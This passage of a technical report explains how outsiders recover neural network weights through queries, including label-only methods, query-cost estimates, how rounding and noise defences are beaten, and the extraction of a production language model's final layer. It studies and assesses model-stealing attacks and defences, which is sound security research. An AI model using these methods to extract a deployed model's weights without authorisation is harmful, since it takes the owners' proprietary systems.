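We can therefore look for a linear formula in x₁, x₂ and B that is zero on C's boundary. Its coefficients for x₁ and x₂ are 6 and −3, which is A's signature multiplied by 6. We can find them without seeing A switch, but we need some boundary points where B is active and others where it is inactive. Otherwise B would be a linear function of the inputs, and we couldn't separate its contribution from A's.

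If a layer has several always-active neurons, we can recover only one mixture of their weights from each neuron in the next layer. With enough mixtures, we can count these neurons and replace them with an equivalent set without ReLUs, but we can't recover the original neurons individually.

Grouping the bends is harder when the formula spans two layers, because any two bends then appear to match. In tests on MNIST networks, three bends were enough to detect a mismatch in layers of 128 or 256 neurons, and four were enough in layers of 64. Ito and colleagues then recovered the combined weights of 1, 2 and 13 always-active neurons in the fourth layers of three networks. The recovered and true sets of directions differed by an angle of about 10⁻⁸. Ito and colleagues, like Carlini and colleagues, assumed in their tests that the outsider can find bends without numerical errors.

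The copy is correct only while the neurons without ReLUs stay active and the omitted ones stay inactive. If there are 20 such neurons and each leaves its usual state on at most one input in a billion, the copy is correct on all but at most 20 inputs in a billion. But the copy lacks the changes of state that random inputs almost never cause, so it may not show behaviour that depends on them.

### Finding the active side without walking

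In September 2026, two groups published sign-recovery methods that use only the normals on either side of a bend. The slope includes the neuron's own incoming weights only on the active side, so the normal there should usually be closer to parallel with those weights, in the same or the opposite direction.

Suppose we know the first neuron's signature, (2, −1), in the example network. The cosine of the angle between the signature and the left normal, (−1, −2), is 0. For the right normal, (4, −7), the cosine is 15/√(5 × 65), or about 0.83. We therefore conclude, correctly, that the neuron is active on the right. The test can fail if the other active neurons contribute a component along the signature and the target neuron's contribution cancels part of it.

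In Normal Alignment, Tang and colleagues treat each bend as a vote on which side is active, and show that the normal on the active side is longer on average. Labels don't reveal lengths, but the true normals differ only by a multiple of the neuron's weights, so the longer normal is also better aligned with those weights. On an MNIST network with four hidden layers, 69% of the votes were right, compared with 61% for the walking method. The difference was larger in the deeper layers of a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers, where the figures were about 70% and 53%. In that network's last hidden layer, the walking method produced a vote at only about 2% of the bends it tried.

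A method's confidence in its wrong answers also matters if an outsider corrects doubtful signs by trial, as Foerster and colleagues did. In the seventh layer of the CIFAR-10 network, the walking method got 9 of 64 signs wrong, and one of these ranked 20th in confidence. To be sure of correcting it, an outsider would have to try all 2⁴⁵ combinations of signs for the 45 neurons from that rank down. With Normal Alignment, the most confident error ranked 60th, so the outsider would have to try only 2⁵, or 32, combinations.

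Tang and colleagues then combined the votes with a system of equations, as Liu and colleagues had done for raw outputs. This recovered all 512 signs in the CIFAR-10 network and all 320 in the MNIST network. Combining the equations with the walking method instead got 469 and 296 right. However, Tang and colleagues assumed that the outsider already had the earlier layers and the signatures of the current one. For the CIFAR-10 network they also calculated the normals from the true weights, but for the MNIST network they used label queries to find them.

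The other method, by Ito and colleagues, compares how much the cosines on each side vary across a neuron's bends and takes the side with more variation as active. The plain cosine works poorly in deeper layers of trained networks, because earlier layers distort the angles and many neurons have similar weights. The method corrects for both effects using the weights and signatures already recovered. With 50 bends per neuron, it found 506 of 510 signs in layers two to five of an MNIST network with 128 neurons per layer, not counting neurons that rarely or never switch. The bends are usually left over from signature recovery, so this step often needs no new queries.

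### A complete recovery from labels

Ito and colleagues used this sign method to carry out the first complete label-only recovery of deep networks trained on real data. They had to solve two more problems with signatures.

The first problem was false groups. Two bends at opposite ends of the same flat piece of boundary share that piece's normal, so they appear to belong together even if different neurons caused them, and the shared normal looks like a neuron's signature. Ito and colleagues reject these false signatures by comparing candidates with the normals they have measured and by checking whether the decision boundary bends where the supposed neuron should switch.

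The second problem was that the bends they had collected did not always determine every weight of a neuron. They searched for more bends to find the missing weights, and used cross-layer extraction where this was not enough. They also corrected some wrong signs by checking them against the normals.

Ito and colleagues trained networks with 16 neurons in each of four or six hidden layers on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, then recovered all neurons except those that were never or almost never active. Every copy gave the same label as its original on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs drawn from a normal distribution. These inputs look nothing like digits or clothes, so we don't know from this test how often the copies would agree with the originals on real images. A copy could also disagree with its original on almost 2,000 of the random inputs, which is far from functional equivalence.

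## How many queries does recovery take?

When a network returns its raw outputs, the most efficient methods have used between 12 and about 300 queries per weight. A network with 100,000 weights takes one to three million queries. Finding the neurons takes relatively few of these, and most are used to measure slopes precisely enough.

### Where the queries go

With one hidden layer, a single long line crosses every neuron's boundary, so the outsider only has to separate the critical points on that line. For h hidden neurons, Jagielski and colleagues put the number of queries at a multiple of h log h.

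In a deep network, a search returns critical points from all layers in no particular order, and the outsider has to continue until every neuron has turned up. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem. Suppose there are N neurons, each equally likely to supply the next point, and k of them are still missing. The next point belongs to a missing neuron with probability k/N, so finding one takes N/k points on average. Adding this up for every k from N down to 1 gives

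N(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N),

which is roughly N log N. For 20 neurons the sum is 72, and the last missing neuron alone accounts for 20 of those points. Carlini and colleagues need at least two points per neuron, so they need more than this. The argument also assumes that all neurons are equally easy to hit. If one neuron supplies only one critical point in 10,000, finding it takes 10,000 points on average, however few other neurons there are.

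At each critical point, the outsider then measures the change of slope along every input. For a first layer with d inputs and h neurons, this takes dh measurements, one per weight. Jagielski and colleagues argue that no method can do much better, because determining about dh unknown weights takes a number of queries at least proportional to dh. Abad and colleagues use all ten outputs of a classifier, which makes the signatures more accurate but doesn't reduce the number of measurements.

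Refining the weights to high precision can take more queries than the rest of the recovery. To refine a neuron's weights, Carlini and colleagues solve a system of equations with one new critical point per equation, so a neuron with 784 inputs needs about 784 new points. Liu and colleagues avoid a separate search by collecting a large pool of critical points at the start and using it for both sorting and refinement. Abad and colleagues tested two other refinement methods that take extra queries, including one that measures slopes over the longest possible interval. With low-precision arithmetic, these methods can make the result worse, because the test that checks whether an interval stays inside one linear region sometimes accepts an interval that crosses a boundary.

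### An estimate for 128 neurons

Jagielski and colleagues give growth rates without constants, but we can work out the constants from the steps of the method. We use a network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output as an example. Testing whether an interval contains a single critical point takes five queries. Measuring a change of slope takes two queries, one on each side of the critical point, if we reuse the output at the point itself. We measure two such changes for each weight, one to find its size and one to find its sign relative to the first weight.

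| Step | Calculation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Finding critical points | 5 × 128 × log₂ 128 | 4,480 |
| Measuring slope changes | 4 × 784 × 128 | 401,408 |
| Finding active sides | 3 × 128 | 384 |
| Output layer | reuses earlier queries | 0 |
| Total | | 406,272 |

The measured figure is 2^20.2, or about 1.2 million, three times the estimate. Using two new queries for every slope would double the count in the second row and bring the total to about 800,000, which still leaves a third of the measured queries unexplained. But most queries probably do go into measuring weights one at a time, as the estimate implies. In the experiments, the number of queries doubled each time the number of hidden neurons doubled, and stayed at 12 per weight from 16 neurons to 128, as we would expect if this step used nearly all the queries.

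Carlini and colleagues used 2^21.5 queries on a network of the same size, about 1.8 million more. Refinement can account for much of the difference. It needs about 784 × 128, or 100,000, new critical points. About half of the searches fail by design, so refinement takes about 200,000 searches, or a million queries at five per search. With the extra queries, the largest error in a weight fell from about 0.3 to about one billionth.

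### Measured totals

These totals are for fully connected networks. One row is for a trained copy of a much larger network, discussed at the end of this section. "784-128-1" means 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output.

| Network | Weights | Method | Access | Queries | Queries per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | Jagielski and colleagues | raw outputs | 2^18.2 (301,000) | 12 |
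| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | Carlini and colleagues | raw outputs | 2^19.2 (602,000) | 24 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | Jagielski and colleagues | raw outputs | 2^20.2 (1.2 million) | 12 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | Carlini and colleagues | raw outputs | 2^21.5 (2.97 million) | 30 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | Rolnick and Körding | raw outputs | 2^22 (4.2 million) | 20,000 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | Carlini and colleagues | raw outputs | 2^16.0 (65,500) | 312 |
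| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | Rolnick and Körding | raw outputs | 2^25 (33.6 million), failed | – |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | Carlini and colleagues | raw outputs | 2^17.1 (140,000) | 227 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | Carlini and colleagues | raw outputs | 2^17.8 (228,000) | 206 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | Carlini and colleagues | raw outputs | 2^18.5 (371,000) | 92 |
| Image classifier | 193 million | Jagielski and colleagues, trained copy | labels and scores | about 130,000 | 0.0007 |

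(Carlini and colleagues list the 10-20-20-1 network with 420 weights, the figure given earlier in this report, but 10 × 20 + 20 × 20 + 20 is 620.)

On the two networks that both groups recovered, the method of Carlini and colleagues took two to two and a half times as many queries as that of Jagielski and colleagues, although Abad and colleagues write that it took 100 times fewer. The large reduction was relative to the algorithm of Rolnick and Körding, which took 64 times as many queries as Carlini and colleagues' method on the smallest network.

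That algorithm is a good example of why a growth rate is a poor guide to the number of queries needed. Rolnick and Körding expect the number of queries for the first layer to grow in proportion to the product of the number of inputs, the number of neurons in the whole network, and the logarithm of the first layer's width. For networks of constant width, this is only slightly more than the number of weights. But the algorithm locates each critical point by repeated subdivision, then fits a plane to it by repeating the subdivision on many short segments nearby. In measurements, it used 20,000 queries per weight.

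Carlini and colleagues used the most queries per weight on the smallest network in the table, about ten times as many as on the 784-128-1 network. They used fewer queries per neuron on the small network, about 3,300 compared with about 23,000 on the large one. But each neuron adds only about 10 weights to the small network and 785 to the large one, so any fixed number of queries per neuron raises the queries per weight far more in the small network.

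Recovering the small network's second hidden layer also takes work that a single layer doesn't need. Measuring slopes at 72 critical points, with four queries for each of ten inputs, would take only 2,880 queries, and refining 20 neurons would add about 2,000. Together these are less than a tenth of the 65,500 queries that the recovery took. Much of the rest probably went into following boundaries around their bends to find missing weights. At each bend, Carlini and colleagues search the edges of a square around the crossing, then double the square's size and search again until it meets another boundary. The recovery takes fewer queries per weight for the 80-40-20-1 network, where 80% of the weights are in the first layer and need few queries to measure.

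### Eight layers, and labels only

For recent work on deeper networks, we can roughly estimate the number of queries from the number of critical points. Liu and colleagues used 3,000 critical points for the fourth layer of an MNIST network with eight neurons per layer, and 100,000 for the fourth layer of a network with 256 neurons per layer. If each point requires one direction for each active neuron in the preceding layer, and each direction takes four queries, the fourth layer takes at most about 100,000 queries in the narrow network and about 50 million in the wide one, which has about 128 active neurons in the preceding layer. These estimates leave out the search for the points, and the wide network has 15 more hidden layers.

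An outsider recovering a wide network may run out of computing time before running out of queries, because they have to compare the critical points with one another.

Each measurement takes more queries when the network returns only labels. Ito and colleagues describe how to measure the direction of the decision boundary at one point, using a separate bisection for each of the network's inputs. At 40 queries per bisection, a network with 784 inputs needs about 31,000 queries for one side of a bend and 63,000 for both. With raw outputs, measuring the slope change at a critical point takes about 3,100. A first-layer neuron also requires measuring two bends with labels, instead of one critical point, so labels take about 40 times as many queries per neuron. For 128 neurons, that makes at least 16 million queries, even if every measured bend is useful.

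In deep networks, most of the bends collected belong to neurons that already have enough. To study the tenth layer of their 20-layer networks, Ito and colleagues collected ten million bends per network and kept only the neurons with at least 50 bends. Measuring all of those bends with label queries would take about 600 billion queries.

### What theory guarantees

With gradient access, the number of queries no longer depends on the number of inputs, because each query returns the slope along all of them. Milli and colleagues proved that a multiple of h log h gradient queries is enough to recover one hidden layer of h neurons if the neurons' incoming weights are linearly independent. For 128 neurons, h log₂ h is 896, compared with the 1.2 million raw-output queries in the table, though the bound leaves out a constant factor.

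The algorithms of Chen, Klivans and Meka and of Daniely and Granot don't assume linear independence, yet need only polynomially many queries for networks with one hidden layer. Daniely and Granot's algorithm requires mild conditions on the weights, but it also covers many networks with two hidden layers, including most of those whose first hidden layer is smaller than both the input and the second hidden layer. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) gives a polynomial bound for PReLU, a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by a learned factor instead of setting them to zero. The bound holds whether the network returns raw outputs or scores, and the number of classes whose scores it returns makes little difference.

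No such guarantee can cover all networks with two hidden layers. Jagielski and colleagues prove this with a network that is zero almost everywhere. They build it from bumps like the one in Chen, Klivans and Meka's example. Each bump takes three ReLUs and is zero except on a short interval of one input. They scale the bumps for k different inputs so that each peaks at 1, add them up, subtract k − 1 and apply one more ReLU. The result is positive only if every one of the k inputs is close to the value where its bump peaks, so the network is zero outside a small box.

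If each input can take p values, the box has p^k possible positions that don't overlap. A query that returns zero rules out only one of them, so in the worst case the outsider has to try them all. With ten pixels of 256 possible values each, there are 256¹⁰ positions, or about 10²⁴, even though the network has only 31 hidden neurons. Choosing the queries cleverly doesn't help, because queries outside the box give no information about where it is, beyond ruling out the position tried. An auditor who has the weights can read the box's position from the 30 biases in the first layer.

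Checking a finished copy is also hard. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks give the same output on every input is NP-hard, even with both sets of weights, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Carlini and colleagues instead compared the networks on a billion random inputs each, which was easy because they had the originals. An outsider would have to send those inputs as queries, over 300 times as many as it took to recover the 784-128-1 network.

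### Why chosen queries beat random examples

Some hardness results concern learning from examples that the learner cannot choose. Rolnick and Körding note that inferring a network from random inputs is hard in general, and that the known exceptions have one or two layers and particular input distributions. For deep networks, Jagielski and colleagues cite Das and colleagues, who prove that statistical query algorithms need a number of examples that grows exponentially with depth to learn networks with random weights. These algorithms use the data only through noisy averages. Ordinary training by gradient descent is usually of this kind, since each step depends on an average over many examples.

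This result doesn't apply to weight recovery, which compares the outputs at a few chosen inputs instead of using averages. The inputs lie just before and just after a boundary, where a single neuron accounts for the whole change of slope. In an average over random inputs, that neuron's effect is mixed with the effects of all the others, and the noise can hide it. Random examples are also very unlikely to include two inputs that lie close together on opposite sides of one boundary and differ in only one pixel.

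The theorem doesn't show that trained networks are equally hard to learn. Gradient descent produced them, so they may have structure that random networks lack. Even where the theorem doesn't apply, recovery may still take many queries, because the argument about boxes applies to chosen queries too.

### Training a copy instead

Training a copy takes far fewer queries. The original in the last row of the table is an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Jagielski and colleagues queried it on about 130,000 pictures from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 categories, and trained a copy on the outputs. The copy's top five predictions included the right category for 86% of test images, compared with 97% for the original. Recovering the original's 193 million weights at 12 queries per weight would take about 2.3 billion queries, if the method worked on such a network at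 all.

However, much of what the copy learned came from the pictures, and the queries were not the main reason for its success. The same kind of network reached 85% when trained on the same pictures with their ordinary ImageNet labels.

Unlabelled pictures can replace queries in smaller experiments too. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Jagielski and colleagues compared ordinary training with a method that also learns from pictures the outsider has not sent to the original. These are the shares of test images on which copy and original agreed:

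| Queries | Ordinary training | With unlabelled pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 54% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 91% |
| 4,000 | 87% | 94% |

When the outsider had unlabelled pictures, making 16 times as many queries raised the copy's agreement with the original by only five percentage points. These were all 50,000 pictures from the original's training set, which a real outsider may not have.

Even if a trained copy agreed with the original on every test image, the outsider would not have the original's weights, as Biswas and colleagues point out. The copy's neurons can have entirely different boundaries, so a bend in the copy is not evidence that the original bends there.

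## Does recovery work on the kinds of network in use?

Most of the networks fully recovered so far have been small and have met conditions that few deployed networks meet. The methods in the previous sections assume that every neuron receives all of the previous layer's outputs and that layers don't widen too much. They also assume that the network calculates with 64-bit numbers and returns its outputs unrounded, and that the outsider can send any input. Networks in use often have convolutional or attention layers, calculate with 16-bit numbers and accept only images or text. Since 2024, researchers have relaxed several of these assumptions, though usually one at a time. They have recovered only the last layer of commercial language models.

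### 16-bit arithmetic and rounded outputs

Recovery needs precise numbers because it measures slopes from differences between nearly equal outputs. A 64-bit number has about 16 significant digits and a 16-bit number about three. Between 4 and 8, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.004 apart. The example network outputs 4.5 at (1, 1), where its slope along x₁ is 4. If it returned 16-bit numbers, a step of 0.0001 along x₁ would not change the output. A step of 0.01 would give a slope of 3.9, and a step of 0.4 would give 4.004. Larger steps give more accurate slopes until they cross a neuron's boundary.

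A 16-bit network also rounds every intermediate sum, so it isn't exactly linear even inside a linear region. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) conclude that query methods don't apply to the 16-bit convolutional networks they study.

The precision of the outputs matters more than the precision of the stored weights. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a 2026 MIT course report, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja rounded a network's weights to 16 bits but kept the rest of the calculation at full precision. The method of Carlini and colleagues still worked almost perfectly. It succeeded in eight of nine attempts with 64-bit outputs, but in none of nine when the outputs were rounded to 32 bits. This rounding changed the outputs by about one part in ten billion, so it seemed to protect the network with almost no loss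 of accuracy.

Noman and colleagues then adapted the method by making the steps as large as possible. They widen each step until the output has changed by at least 64 rounding units, which keeps the error in the slope below about 1.5%. A query at the midpoint checks that the network is still linear over that distance. They tested this on networks with 20 inputs and 10 hidden neurons, and with 40 inputs and 20 hidden neurons:

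| Output precision | Average relative error from rounding | Original method | Adapted method, 10 neurons | Adapted method, 20 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 18 bits | – | – | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 16 bits | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 8 bits | 10⁻³ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Some of the adapted method's successes were inaccurate, because a copy counted as a success if its average error was less than half the average size of the output. The best copies at 32 bits were accurate to about one part in 10,000, but at 18 bits some were off by 30%. The method also takes many queries. It used 7.7 million at 32 bits on a network with 3,240 weights, or about 2,400 per weight.

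With coarser rounding, the steps have to be larger, and eventually no linear region is wide enough for them. Noman and colleagues therefore call 8-bit outputs safe. However, in their only test on a network with two hidden layers, the copy had an average error of about 11% even at 8 bits. All their networks were tiny and trained on random data, so we don't know how coarse the rounding must be to prevent recovery of a network in use.

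An owner could add random noise to the outputs instead, but an outsider can repeat each query and average the answers. Averaging n answers reduces independent noise by a factor of √n, so making it 1,000 times smaller takes a million repetitions. Noise therefore increases the number of queries recovery needs but does not rule it out, and it makes every honest user's answers less accurate. Returning only labels does not rule out recovery either, since researchers have recovered small networks from labels alone.

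Even 64-bit arithmetic is not always precise enough. In *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, Chen, Dong and colleagues found that refining the weights often failed for some neurons in networks with 784 inputs and two hidden layers, so they could not recover the second layer. They saw the same failure in large ReLU networks and could not find the cause. For their tests with two hidden layers, they shrank the images of digits to 14 by 14 pixels.

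### Restricted inputs

Researchers have made the least progress on removing the assumption that the outsider can send any input. Wu, Liu and colleagues still rely on it in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (November 2026).

An image service typically accepts only whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255. Many critical points lie outside this range, so an outsider who can send only valid images would never find some of the neurons. This does little harm if the copy only has to work on images, because a neuron that is always on or always off for valid images contributes only a linear function to the output on those images.

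The whole-number steps are a bigger problem, because an outsider can't move a pixel closer to a boundary than the nearest brightness level. The outsider might still be able to calculate where the boundary is from the straight pieces on either side, as in the search for one hidden layer, if those pieces are long enough. Even this isn't possible with text, because a language model takes tokens (words or parts of words) from a fixed list, with no small steps between them.

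### Layers that widen

Earlier work treated widening layers mainly as an obstacle to finding signs. Chen, Dong and colleagues found that strong widening also prevents signature recovery. They confirmed this by running Carlini and colleagues' code on a network with 10 inputs and two hidden layers of 30 neurons.

The cause is the same shortage of equations that affects deep networks. About 15 of the 30 first-layer neurons are active at a typical critical point, but ten inputs give only ten equations for the 15 weights from those neurons. The method therefore fails if a layer is much more than twice as wide as the one before. Language models often exceed this limit, with blocks that contain a layer four times as wide as its input.

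### Convolutional layers

A neuron in a convolutional layer takes its inputs from a small patch of the image, and neurons at different positions share one set of weights, called a filter. A 5-by-5 filter fits into a 28-by-28 image in 576 positions, so it produces 576 neurons with only 25 different weights. A fully connected layer of 576 neurons on the same image would have over 450,000 weights.

Convolutional networks have fewer unknowns, but many also use max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several neighbouring outputs. Because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), the network's slope can change where two of these outputs, a and b, are equal, even if no neuron's sum is zero there. The change depends on the difference between two neurons' weights, so an outsider who mistook such a point for a critical point would calculate a signature that belongs to no neuron.

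Several groups published methods for convolutional networks in the first half of 2026. *Model Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks with Max-Pooling* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that assigns critical points to the right place in convolutional layers and recovers accurate weights. *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also deals with pooling. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Lei and colleagues, 2026) and *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) present methods that work with labels alone.

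### PReLU and Leaky ReLU

PReLU multiplies negative sums by a learned factor s, and Leaky ReLU multiplies them by a fixed one. Both functions are piecewise linear, so neurons that use them still have critical points. If the first neuron of the example network used PReLU with s = 0.1, it would contribute (6, −3) to the slope on its active side and (0.6, −0.3) on the other. The change at the boundary, (5.4, −2.7), is still a multiple of the incoming weights (2, −1), so we can recover the signature as before.

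The active side is harder to find because the neuron now affects the output on both sides. Chen, Dong and colleagues tried the neuron wiggle on a network with two hidden layers of 200 PReLU neurons, all with s above 0.9. It got about a quarter of the signs wrong, and using ten times as many critical points corrected none of them.

They therefore compare the neuron's contributions on the two sides. In the example, these are 3 and 0.3 times the incoming weights, so s is 0.1 and the side with the larger contribution is active. In practice, they get more accurate results by treating each PReLU neuron as a pair of neurons, one for positive sums and one for negative sums, and finding s from the next layer's weights. They recovered every weight of a network with 60 hidden neurons, trained to distinguish 4s from 5s, to within about two ten-billionths, using 4.5 million queries.

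This method has two limitations. It assumes that s is less than 1, and it fails as soon as a hidden layer is wider than the layer before, because PReLU never sets a neuron's output to zero and so never removes an unknown. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Slope and Structure Restrictions*, removed both limitations, using only labels. The first is avoidable because

PReLU with factor s, applied to z = −s × (PReLU with factor 1/s, applied to −z).

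A neuron with s = 2 is therefore equivalent to one that faces the other way with s = 0.5, and a copy can use either version. For widening layers, Ma and colleagues used the fact that the outputs are not independent. If ten inputs feed 30 PReLU neurons, the 30 outputs can vary in only ten directions within a linear region, so they satisfy 20 linear constraints there. Ma and colleagues calculated the exact number of constraints and tested their method on several hundred widening networks.

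Results for Leaky ReLU are mixed. Biswas and colleagues found that it had an advantage over ReLU in their largest synthetic network, but not in every network and layer. Even with access to the true weights, they produced copies of two CIFAR-10 networks that agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of inputs.

### Smooth activation functions

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extends recovery to several other activation functions, both from raw outputs and from labels. One is HardTanh, which limits a sum to the range from −1 to 1, so each neuron has two parallel boundaries, one at each limit. Another is ELU, which is linear for positive sums but curved for negative ones.

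GELU and SiLU, which many language models use, are smooth everywhere. SiLU(z) is z/(1 + e^(−z)). Far from zero, it is almost the same as ReLU. It is about −0.0005 at z = −10 and 9.9995 at z = 10, where ReLU is 0 and 10. Near zero, it curves where ReLU has a sharp corner, so the boundary of a SiLU neuron is a band of inputs where the network's slope changes gradually.

Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, use this band in two ways. They compare the nearly linear zones on either side of it, much as one compares slopes on either side of a ReLU boundary, and they use higher-order derivatives, which measure how quickly the slope changes.

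Suppose the first neuron of the example network used SiLU and its sum were zero at some input. SiLU's second derivative at zero is 0.5. The neuron's contribution to the slope then changes at a rate of 3 × 0.5 × 2 × (2, −1) = (6, −3) as x₁ increases, and 3 × 0.5 × (−1) × (2, −1) = (−3, 1.5) as x₂ increases. Both are multiples of the incoming weights, (2, −1). Elsewhere in the band the size of the change differs, but its direction is usually the same, so if no other neuron is in its own band, we don't need to find the exact boundary. This may be why Asselineau and colleagues found signatures easier to recover for several of these functions than for ReLU. They can also identify the activation function if the owner keeps it secret.

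However, rounding errors affect curvature more than slope. With a step of 0.01, calculating the slope multiplies them by about 100, while calculating the curvature, which is a second derivative, multiplies them by about 10,000.

### The last layer of a language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two of OpenAI's language models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20 in queries. They didn't need critical points because this layer is linear.

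A language model's last layer multiplies an internal list of numbers, h, by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary, producing one raw output per token. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but h has only 1,024 entries in Ada and 2,048 in Babbage, so the raw outputs follow a pattern that an outsider can detect.

A model with three tokens and two entries in h might have a matrix W with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If h is (2, 1), the outputs are 2, 1 and 3. If h is (1, 4), they are 1, 4 and 5. The third output is always the sum of the first two, so every possible list of outputs lies in the same plane. An outsider who collects outputs for enough different prompts can find the number of entries in h by counting the independent directions in those outputs.

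The same directions determine W only up to an invertible matrix G, because replacing W by WG and h by G⁻¹h leaves every output unchanged. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues find the directions with singular value decomposition. Any sufficiently varied set of prompts will do, so small steps in the input aren't necessary.

The companies' interfaces returned only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, not the full list of raw outputs. But users could raise the raw output of any token they chose, and the logarithm of the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is the difference between their raw outputs. The researchers could therefore work out the whole list by raising a few tokens at a time into the top group. They also found the length of h for GPT-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the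 method harder to use.

The method doesn't extend to earlier layers, which are not linear. Kurian and Aysu (2025) wrote in *Train to Defend* that nobody had yet demonstrated neuron-by-neuron recovery on a large language model. Since then, researchers have begun to study attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. Kim and Kim's algorithm covers a small Transformer with one ReLU layer, and Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) address attention in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models*.

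### Measuring the hardware

Someone with physical access to the chip running a network can measure the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, which depend on the numbers it is processing. According to Qaiss and colleagues, earlier studies recovered only a few weights from such measurements, mostly in the first layers of small networks, or assumed that the preceding weights were known.

Qaiss and colleagues asked whether better equipment would be enough to recover a whole network. They simulated noise-free measurements of an eight-layer convolutional network with about 550,000 weights and 16-bit arithmetic. They could not find every weight exactly with 150,000 measurements, although fewer than ten reveal a secret key of AES, a standard encryption method, in the same setting.

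One reason is that rounding can hide the difference between two possible weights. If a running sum is 8, the next larger 16-bit number is about 8.008. Adding 0.0030 or 0.0031 leaves the sum at 8, so weights that produce these two values give the same measurement. This happens many times in a long sum. The other reason is that a classifier gradually discards information about its input, so the numbers in deeper layers vary less, which makes it harder to tell two possible weights apart.

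Making a copy that is merely as accurate as the original took far fewer measurements, about 5,000 for this network and 20,000 for a network with 11 layers. For a network with 21 layers, 200,000 measurements were not enough. With realistic noise, recovering even the first layer of a network took more than ten million measurements.

Coqueret and colleagues combine measurements with queries in *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2024). They use the measurements only to find out which neurons are active, which lets them split the network into linear parts. They then recover the weights from the labels the network returns for their queries. They tested this on several architectures running on a microcontroller, including some that are not fully connected.

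### Defences built into the network

Carlini and colleagues point out that cryptographers took decades to design encryption that withstands chosen queries, so it would be surprising if neural networks withstood them by accident. Other researchers have tried to make networks harder to recover by changing their weights or layers.

Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga (2020), in *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models*, insert small convolutional networks between existing layers. They train each one to pass on its inputs with only a slight distortion, so that it adds neuron boundaries without affecting most predictions. In most of their tests on handwritten digits, accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points, though in the worst case it fell from 99.11% to 96.64%. The extra layers also make the network slower.

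Chabanne and colleagues took images with small changes that fooled the original network, and found that between 12% and 43% of them no longer fooled the protected version. This shows that the decision boundaries had moved. It doesn't show that the weights were safe, because they never tried to recover a protected network. The added neurons are ordinary ReLU neurons, so a method that can handle the extra depth could recover them too.

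Kurian and Aysu's defence, TraintoDefend, adds a penalty during training for differences between the weights of neurons in the same layer. On MNIST, it changed accuracy by between −0.92 and +0.83 percentage points, and it doesn't slow the network down. Existing methods recovered the unprotected networks in 14 minutes to four hours but didn't recover any of the protected networks within a 48-hour limit.

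Kurian and Aysu argue that similar neurons switch together, so an outsider measures their combined effect. But if two neurons have exactly the same weights and bias, the combined effect still gives the right signature. Two copies of the example's first neuron, with outgoing weights 3 and 1, would change the slope by (8, −4), which is a multiple of (2, −1). A single neuron with outgoing weight 4 could replace both. If the neurons differ slightly, an outsider can separate them by taking small enough steps.

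Kurian and Aysu calculated that, in one protected network, a random input would fall between the boundaries of the two least similar neurons with a probability of at most 0.0017, compared with 0.74 without protection. They treat this as the probability that recovery succeeds, but the search doesn't need random inputs to fall there, because almost any line crosses both boundaries.

Wu, Liu and colleagues checked where the older method failed. They took about 1.6 million small steps around critical points in six protected networks. No step of up to about 0.00003 crossed two first-layer boundaries at once. The individual measurements were fine, but the method grouped them by neuron incorrectly. It treated two measurements as belonging to the same neuron if about ten of the 784 weights agreed after rescaling, and in the protected networks, measurements from different neurons often passed this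 test. In a network with 64 neurons in the first layer, the method mixed up all 64.

Wu and colleagues replaced this test with one that compares all the available weights and the bias under a single scale. The older method had recovered no first-layer signatures in the six networks, but the new one recovered all of them, with a relative error of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷. They did not try to recover the signs or the later layers. Foerster and colleagues found that similar weights also make signs harder to recover, so the defence may still slow an outsider down.

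## What do a network's linear regions and decision boundaries show?

Once we have a network's weights, we can rewrite the network as a list of linear models, one for each linear region. Within a region, the coefficients show exactly how the output depends on each input. But the list can be very long. In one credit-risk network, most applicants in the training data shared their region with no other applicant, and it isn't clear that a formula covering only one applicant explains anything.

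### From weights to a list of linear models

The activation pattern at an input determines both the local linear model and the region where that model applies. Take the example network again:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) + 0.5.

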